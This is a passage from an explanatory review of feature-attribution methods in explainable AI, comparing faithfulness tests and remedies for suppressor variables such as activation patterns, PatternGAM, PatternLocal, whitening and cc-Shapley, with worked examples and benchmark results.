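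### Three tests of faithfulness, three winners

If the SAP can't serve as a universal standard, we might fall back on requiring that an explanation be faithful to the model. Shanklin and colleagues show that this doesn't lead to a single standard either. They compare infidelity with two tests that look only at the features an explanation ranks highest:

- Sufficiency keeps only those features and measures how far the model's score falls. A small fall is better.
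- Comprehensiveness removes those features and keeps the rest. A large fall is better.

The example uses a constructed model with four features, which outputs 20 for the input being explained. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations, each of which selects its two highest-scored features. The best value in each column is in bold.

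| Scores for the four features | Selected features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each test. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 perfectly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation is supposed to show. A list of features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and not every list satisfies both.

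They apply this to US lenders, who must state the principal reasons when they reject an applicant. The reasons must describe "the factors actually considered or scored", which suggests that a lender can't leave out a factor just because it is a suppressor. But the notices are also supposed to help applicants improve or correct their records, and common ways of selecting reasons can conflict with that purpose.

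Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons would. Shanklin and colleagues don't say which ranking is right, because that depends on what a "principal reason" is.

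None of the three tests uses the target, so choosing among them doesn't settle the dispute over suppressors. If an explanation may select only one feature for the earlier input with x1 = 0.2 and x2 = −0.7, the suppressor x2 scores better on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Keeping only x2 preserves 0.50 of the 0.64 output, while keeping only x1 preserves 0.14.

It is therefore better to decide which question to answer before choosing a score. The table lists common questions, including the two that Sarpong and Commey assign to the versions of SHAP. The last column refers to the suppressor in the two-feature example.

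| Question | What answers it | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature associated with the target on its own? | A test of association, or a model with only that feature | Zero |
| Does the feature help once the others are known? | Retraining without it, or conditional permutation | Positive |
| How much accuracy would this model lose if the feature's values became unrelated to everything else? | Permutation importance | Positive |
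| How would this prediction change if only this input went back to its baseline? | Marginal SHAP for a linear model, or a direct test | Usually not zero |
| How does the expected prediction change when we learn the feature's value? | Conditional SHAP, averaged over what else we already know | Usually not zero |
| Does the model's output vary with the feature across the population? | The activation pattern for linear relations, or a comparison of groups | Zero if the correction is optimal |
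| Would changing the feature in the world change the target? | An experiment or a causal model | Zero here, but not for the drug |

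## Can attribution methods be built that ignore suppressors?

Attribution methods can ignore suppressors in linear and additive models if they account for how the features vary together in the data. For deep networks, the available methods reduce the attribution given to suppressors but don't eliminate it. The method with the clearest guarantee, cc-Shapley, needs a causal diagram and describes the data rather than any particular model.

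### Weights and patterns

The 2014 brain-imaging paper that introduced the two-feature example also proposed a remedy, the activation pattern. It multiplies a linear model's weights by the covariance matrix of the features:

> a = Cov(x) · w

Each entry of the result is the covariance of one feature with the model's output. In the two-feature example with correlated noise, the entries are

> a1 = α(1 + s1²) − α·c²·s1² = α(1 + s1²(1 − c²))
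> a2 = α·c·s1·s2 − α·(c·s1/s2)·s2² = 0

The suppressor x2 covaries with the output through the noise it shares with x1 and through the model's correction for that noise. These two contributions cancel exactly, so in the worked case x2 has a pattern value of 0 even though its weight is −0.71. For x1, the weight is 0.70 and the pattern value is 0.91.

*Theoretical Behavior* uses the covariance of the noise alone, which gives x1 a smaller value, α·s1²(1 − c²), and still gives the suppressor zero. But when c = 1, as in the simplest version of the example, x1 also gets zero, even though it is the only feature that contains the label. Using the full covariance avoids this.

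The weights describe how to combine the features to recover the label, which Gjølbye and colleagues call a backward model. The pattern, divided by the variance of the output, describes how the features change as the output changes, which they call a forward model. In the worked case, when the output is one unit higher, x1 is 1.42 units higher on average and x2 is the same. In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues call the strengths with which the label enters each feature, here 1 and 0, the "signal pattern". The optimal model's activation pattern is proportional to this signal pattern.

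The suppressor gets zero attribution only if the model cancels the noise completely. The table compares three models that give x1 the same weight but correct for the noise to different degrees.

| Correction for the noise | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 | Pattern of x1 | Pattern of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.70 | −0.71 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Half | 0.70 | −0.36 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| None | 0.70 | 0 | 1.27 | 0.36 |

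As with FIRM, the less the model uses the suppressor, the higher the suppressor's pattern score. A model may use the suppressor too little because its training method penalises large weights. Gjølbye and colleagues state the guarantee for linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, only when it is trained without this penalty.

The same formula works for a linear probe inside a neural network. In the earlier invented film-review example, the pattern assigns zero to the horror feature if the probe's subtraction removes all the variation that feature shares with the gloomy-word feature.

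### From one layer to many

In 2018, Kindermans and colleagues extended the activation pattern to deep networks with PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Both methods estimate a pattern for every neuron from the data, then pass a signal backwards through the network. PatternNet uses the patterns in place of the weights, and PatternAttribution uses each weight multiplied by its pattern.

With a single layer, both methods reduce to the calculation above, which explains why they did so well on the linear benchmark with 64 pixels. Adding hidden layers can break the guarantee even when it doesn't change what the network computes. Suppose one hidden neuron copies x1, another copies x2, and the output neuron combines them with the optimal weights. At the output neuron, PatternNet correctly gives the copy of x2 zero and passes the whole score to the copy of x1. But the pattern for the neuron that copies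 x1 includes x2, because x1 and x2 share noise. In the worked case, x2 ends up with 28% of the score of x1.

PatternAttribution gives x2 a score of zero here, because the neuron that copies x1 has no weight on x2. If that neuron makes half of the correction and the output neuron makes the rest, x2 gets a score about 8% as large as x1's, with the opposite sign. These methods work neuron by neuron, and individual neurons may not cancel the noise even though the whole network does. This may partly explain the weaknesses that Gjølbye and colleagues say both methods showed on the nonlinear tasks of *XAI-TRIS*.

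### Additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) predicts by adding up one curve per feature, and sometimes one surface per pair of features:

> g(expected y) = sum of fi(xi) + sum of fjk(xj, xk)

The function g converts probabilities to a scale on which the terms add up. People often regard such models as transparent because they can plot each curve. But a suppressor's curve slopes too, and a reader may take the slope as evidence that the feature is related to the target.

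Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, propose PatternGAM to fix this. In slides with the same title, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give two versions of the calculation. One divides the covariance of a feature's curve with the model's output by the variance of the output. The other takes each curve separately and uses it as the only input to a logistic regression that predicts the target:

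> new curve = bi · fi(xi) + di

The regression estimates bi and di. If a feature is independent of the target, its curve is too, so with enough data bi is zero and the new curve is flat.

The slides describe both versions as satisfying the SAP, but in general only the regression does. In the two-feature model with half of the optimal correction, the covariance version gives x1 a score of 1.09 and the suppressor −0.09. Because the regression uses the target directly, it gives the suppressor a flat curve no matter how much of the noise the model cancels.

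This makes the regression less informative about the model. Multiplying a curve by 1,000 makes bi a thousand times smaller, so the new curve stays the same. The model therefore determines only the shape of the new curve, while the data determine its height and direction. In a model that uses MIMIC-IV hospital records to predict deaths, Clark and colleagues found a feature that was predictive alone but that the model barely used, a somewhat informative feature that the model used in the opposite direction, and a classical suppressor. A user would have to look at both the old and the new curves to notice such cases.

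Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, advise restraint in calling additive models interpretable, because different sets of curves can make the same predictions. If features x1 and x2 are exact copies, a model that uses 6x1 − 5x2 makes the same predictions as one that uses only x1. PatternGAM removes some of this ambiguity, since its regression turns 6x1 and −5x2 into the same curve. But if the model uses only x1, the curve for x2 is already flat before the regression, and no rescaling can show that x2 is just as informative.

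Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular attribution methods on *XAI-TRIS*, measured with a version of the earth mover's distance that doesn't penalise a method for leaving out informative pixels. They also apply PatternGAM to COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, and propose a related method, PatternQLR, for polynomial models.

### A pattern for each prediction

PatternLocal, by Gjølbye and colleagues, applies the activation pattern to single predictions of any model. It works as follows:

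1. Fit a linear approximation to the model around the input, using LIME, a version of SHAP or the gradient. This gives a list of weights w.
2. Give each training example a weight that falls with its distance from the input.
3. Compute the approximation's output w·x for each training example.
4. Calculate how each feature covaries with that output, using the weights from step 2, and divide by the output's variance plus a small constant.

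The constant keeps the result stable when there are few nearby examples. Gjølbye and colleagues use the approximation's output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

In their nonlinear example, where x3 cancels a distractor in x1 and x2 and the label is the sign of s1·s2, the gradient has weights that satisfy w1 − w2 + w3 = 0. If the distractor has variance v, then x3 covaries with x1 by v, with x2 by −v and with itself by v, so

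> Cov(x3, w·x) = v·(w1 − w2 + w3) = 0

PatternLocal gives the suppressor a score of zero, while x1 and x2 keep scores proportional to their gradients. This separates x1 and x2 from the suppressor, which the strict SAP can't do.

However, the proof uses covariances over the whole population, while step 4 uses covariances weighted towards the input. The two agree only if the weighting is so broad that nearby examples count for little more than distant ones. For an input with s1 = 1 and s2 = −1, a distractor with variance 1, and weights in step 2 that follow a Gaussian curve with standard deviation h, the suppressor's score is 2/(1 + h²) times that of either informative feature, x1 or x2. This ratio is 0.02 at h = 10 and 1 at h = 1, and it approaches 2 as h approaches zero, where PatternLocal reproduces the gradient. A broad weighting works here because the features have the same covariances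 everywhere. If the covariances differed between regions, it could give the wrong correction.

### What does PatternLocal need to work well?

PatternLocal's good benchmark results depend partly on settings that its developers chose using the true masks. For each dataset and signal strength, they tried 200 combinations of settings and kept the one whose attributions came closest to those masks on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, including the width h, while LIME had one and several other methods had none. A user with ordinary data has no true masks and would have to choose the settings some other way. Each search took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores.

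On *XAI-TRIS*, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods in the XOR and rigid tasks, although edge filters did as well or better in the rigid task with correlated noise. The experiment most relevant to suppressors kept signal strength fixed in the XOR task and gradually replaced uncorrelated noise with correlated noise. PatternLocal's performance stayed stable, while every other method got worse. Fixing signal strength removed the variation that made the original benchmark hard to interpret.

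The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are less favourable. Each image has 16,384 pixels and there were only 2,500 training images, so Gjølbye and colleagues applied PatternLocal and LIME to superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. The table gives the results for all importance scores and for scores above 0.9 of the maximum. EMD is the earth mover's distance (lower is better), and "Share" is the fraction of the importance that falls on the lesions.

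| Method | EMD, all scores | Share, all scores | EMD, top scores | Share, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3.1% | 0.102 | 17.3% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 2.9% | 0.196 | 2.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 10.6% | 0.166 | 46.2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 10.2% | 0.158 | 44.6% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 4.4% | 0.185 | 0% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal did better than LIME but worse than every other method, including the edge filters. With only the top scores, it had the lowest distance, but integrated gradients and gradient SHAP placed a much larger share of their importance on the lesions, though those shares varied widely between images. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that the top scores are the more realistic comparison, since users mostly look at the most important regions. That is reasonable, but these figures fit the more limited claim that PatternLocal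 improves on LIME, not their conclusion that it consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

Gjølbye and colleagues also applied the method to brain recordings of people imagining movements and found the explanations physiologically plausible. This check can't rule out suppressors, because no one knows for certain which channels are informative.

PatternLocal also assumes that a feature means roughly the same thing in every example. This is plausible for brain scans in a standard position, but in ordinary photographs the same pixel may show an animal in one picture and the sky in another.

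### Whitening the inputs

Suppression depends on correlations between features, so one might try to remove them before training. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes all features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five such transformations, one of which only approximates whitening, on *XAI-TRIS* images with 8 × 8 pixels. They trained linear classifiers, fully connected networks and convolutional networks on the transformed images and scored 16 attribution methods.

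The transformations were:

- Sphering, which whitens the data with the inverse square root of the covariance matrix.
- Optimal signal preservation, which does the same with the correlation matrix.
- Symmetric orthogonalisation, which looks for uncorrelated features as close as possible to the originals. For data with a mean of zero, this is the same as sphering up to scale.
- Cholesky whitening, which leaves the first pixel alone and makes each later pixel uncorrelated with the ones before it.
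- Partial regression, which replaces each pixel with the part that the other pixels can't predict. The results may still be correlated.

The table compares the average results with a calculation for the two-feature worked case. The middle column gives the size of the suppressor's optimal weight as a percentage of the informative feature's weight, with both features scaled to a variance of 1.

| Transformation | Weight of x2 relative to x1 | Average result on correlated backgrounds |
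|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | Worse than on uncorrelated backgrounds |
| Sphering | 39% | Nearly as good as on uncorrelated backgrounds |
| Symmetric orthogonalisation | 39% | Nearly as good as on uncorrelated backgrounds |
| Optimal signal preservation | 29% | Nearly as good as on uncorrelated backgrounds |
| Cholesky whitening | 63% | Some improvement |
| Partial regression | 0% | Some improvement |

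The study shows the size of the gains only in plots. The gains varied considerably between attribution methods and model types, and some methods didn't improve. In the detailed results for symmetric orthogonalisation, the earth mover's score rose slightly and the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

Partial regression gives the suppressor a weight of zero in the two-feature case but was among the least effective transformations in the experiment. Clark and colleagues say that the theoretical result won't hold with more features, but it does for an optimal linear model. If no feature is an exact combination of the others, the weight on each transformed feature equals the original feature's activation pattern multiplied by a positive number, so every suppressor gets a weight of zero however many features there are. The poor performance is more likely due to the smoothed background,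 where neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. This makes regressing each pixel on all the others numerically unstable, and the small residuals may be mostly error.

Whitening also changes what the features mean. In the two-feature example, partial regression replaces x1 with x1 − (c·s1/s2)·x2, so the noise is corrected before the data reach the model. If the second instrument failed, the predictions would get worse, just as they would without whitening, even though the attribution method assigns "x2" no importance.

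Sphering also subtracts some of x1 from x2, so the transformed x2 contains part of the label and is no longer a suppressor. Its weight of 39% therefore doesn't violate the SAP for the transformed features, but it will mislead a user who thinks it refers to the original x2. Clark and colleagues warn that this kind of mixing is unavoidable when the data have more underlying sources than features. The two-feature example has three sources, the label and two separate noises.

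### Carbohydrates and diabetes

The methods so far use correlations in the data, while cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley", uses a causal diagram. Martin and Haufe start from Shapley values that measure how much a feature changes the expected target, given a context S of other features:

> ordinary importance = E[Y given Xj and S] − E[Y given S]

An ordinary Shapley value averages this difference over all possible contexts. The causal version instead sets the context features by intervention, written "do":

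> causal importance = E[Y given Xj and do(S)] − E[Y given do(S)]

In the earlier diabetes example, patients with a glucose reading of 130 have about an 18% chance of diabetes. Learning that one of them ate 100 units of carbohydrate at breakfast lowers that chance to almost zero, so carbohydrates get a negative ordinary score.

Now suppose a doctor could set everyone's glucose to 130, regardless of its usual causes. The reading would then contain no information about breakfast or diabetes, and the chance of diabetes would be the overall rate of 15% whatever the patient had eaten. Carbohydrates have zero importance both in this context and without any context, so their cc-Shapley value is zero. The table gives both kinds of score for two patients with a reading of 130.

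| Carbohydrates eaten | Chance of diabetes | Ordinary score, carbohydrates | Ordinary score, glucose | cc-Shapley, carbohydrates | cc-Shapley, glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.4% | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.04% | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |

Glucose keeps its score because setting a patient's breakfast by intervention has the same effect on the calculation as observing it. So cc-Shapley still uses the information about breakfast, but only to interpret the glucose reading. However, the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction. For the first patient, the chance of diabetes is 0.84 above the average, but the cc-Shapley values add up to 0.44.

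The guarantee covers every feature whose paths to the target in the causal diagram are all blocked, for instance by a collider. Such a feature gets zero attribution in every context. Observing a collider can open a path, but intervening on it removes the arrows that point to it, so the path stays blocked.

Collider bias can also distort the score of an informative feature, and the SAP does not prevent this. In another simulated example, Martin and Haufe predict diabetes from body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and average blood sugar. A high BMI raises the risk of diabetes and also directly raises both sugar measures. Ordinary Shapley values make a high BMI look protective, while cc-Shapley gives it the expected positive relation to diabetes.

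Other causal versions of the Shapley value don't solve the breakfast problem as well. Martin and Haufe compare several:

- Do-Shapley also intervenes on the feature it is scoring. It gives both carbohydrates and glucose zero, because neither causes diabetes in the example.
- Causal Shapley values measure effects on the model's output instead of the disease, and again give carbohydrates a negative score.
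- A modified form of asymmetric Shapley values, which reveal causes before their effects, gives the right result for breakfast. But if a disease affects one symptom only through another, it gives the more distant symptom zero even though that symptom is associated with the disease.

### Testing cc-Shapley, and what it costs

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. In every system, they measured how the target depended on a feature X1 by itself, with another feature X2 observed, and with X2 set by intervention. When X2 was mainly a collider between X1 and the target, observing X2 usually changed the result a lot, while intervening on it left the result the same as for X1 alone. They used the DirectLiNGAM algorithm to infer the causal diagrams from the data, which is possible for linear systems with non-Gaussian noise like these.

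They also used real measurements of eight proteins in cells, predicting the level of one, PKA, from the other seven and using a causal diagram from earlier research. On its own, the protein PKC had a slight positive relation to PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. The diagram contains several colliders between PKC and PKA, so collider bias is a plausible explanation for the difference. But nobody knows the correct scores for these data, so agreement with the result for PKC alone is limited evidence that the cc-Shapley values are right.

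The method takes a lot of computation because it fits two models per feature for every possible context. Without shortcuts, that means 896 fits for seven features and about 21 million for 20. Martin and Haufe mention faster approximations but didn't test them.

A valid causal diagram is often harder to obtain than computing time, and generally requires expert knowledge. The method assumes that the diagram omits no hidden common causes. It also assumes that each variable has a fixed meaning, so it can't work directly on the pixels of ordinary images.

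In its main form, cc-Shapley estimates how the features relate to the target under the best possible predictions, rather than explaining a particular trained model. Two hospitals with different models would therefore get the same scores if their data came from the same process. Martin and Haufe consider replacing the target with a model's output, but point out that collider bias between the features would remain a problem for ordinary Shapley values.

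### Comparing the remedies

The table shows whether each method assigns zero attribution to suppressors, whether it can credit features that matter only in combination, and whether it describes the model that someone wants explained.

| Method | Zero for suppressors? | Keeps interactions? | Describes the given model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern | If the model cancels the noise fully | No | Yes, through its output |
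| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Not reliably with hidden layers | Partly | Yes |
| PatternGAM with regression | Yes, for single-feature curves | Only through terms for pairs | Partly: the shape of each curve |
| PatternLocal | Only with suitable settings and data | Yes, near the input | Yes, through a linear approximation |
| Whitening | Not in general | Depends on the attribution method | No, it requires a new model with mixed features |
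| cc-Shapley | Yes, if the diagram is right and implies the independence | Yes | No |

PatternLocal and cc-Shapley both keep interactions between features, but only cc-Shapley assigns the coin zero attribution in the earlier example of the survey with scrambled answers. PatternLocal assigns equal attribution to the coin and the recorded answer because it uses only the data and the model.

No method can do everything in the table for every model. If a model makes only half of the optimal correction, its output still varies with the suppressor. A score that describes this variation must give the suppressor a nonzero value, but the SAP requires zero. PatternGAM and cc-Shapley avoid the conflict by using the target, which also makes their scores less informative about what the model has learned.
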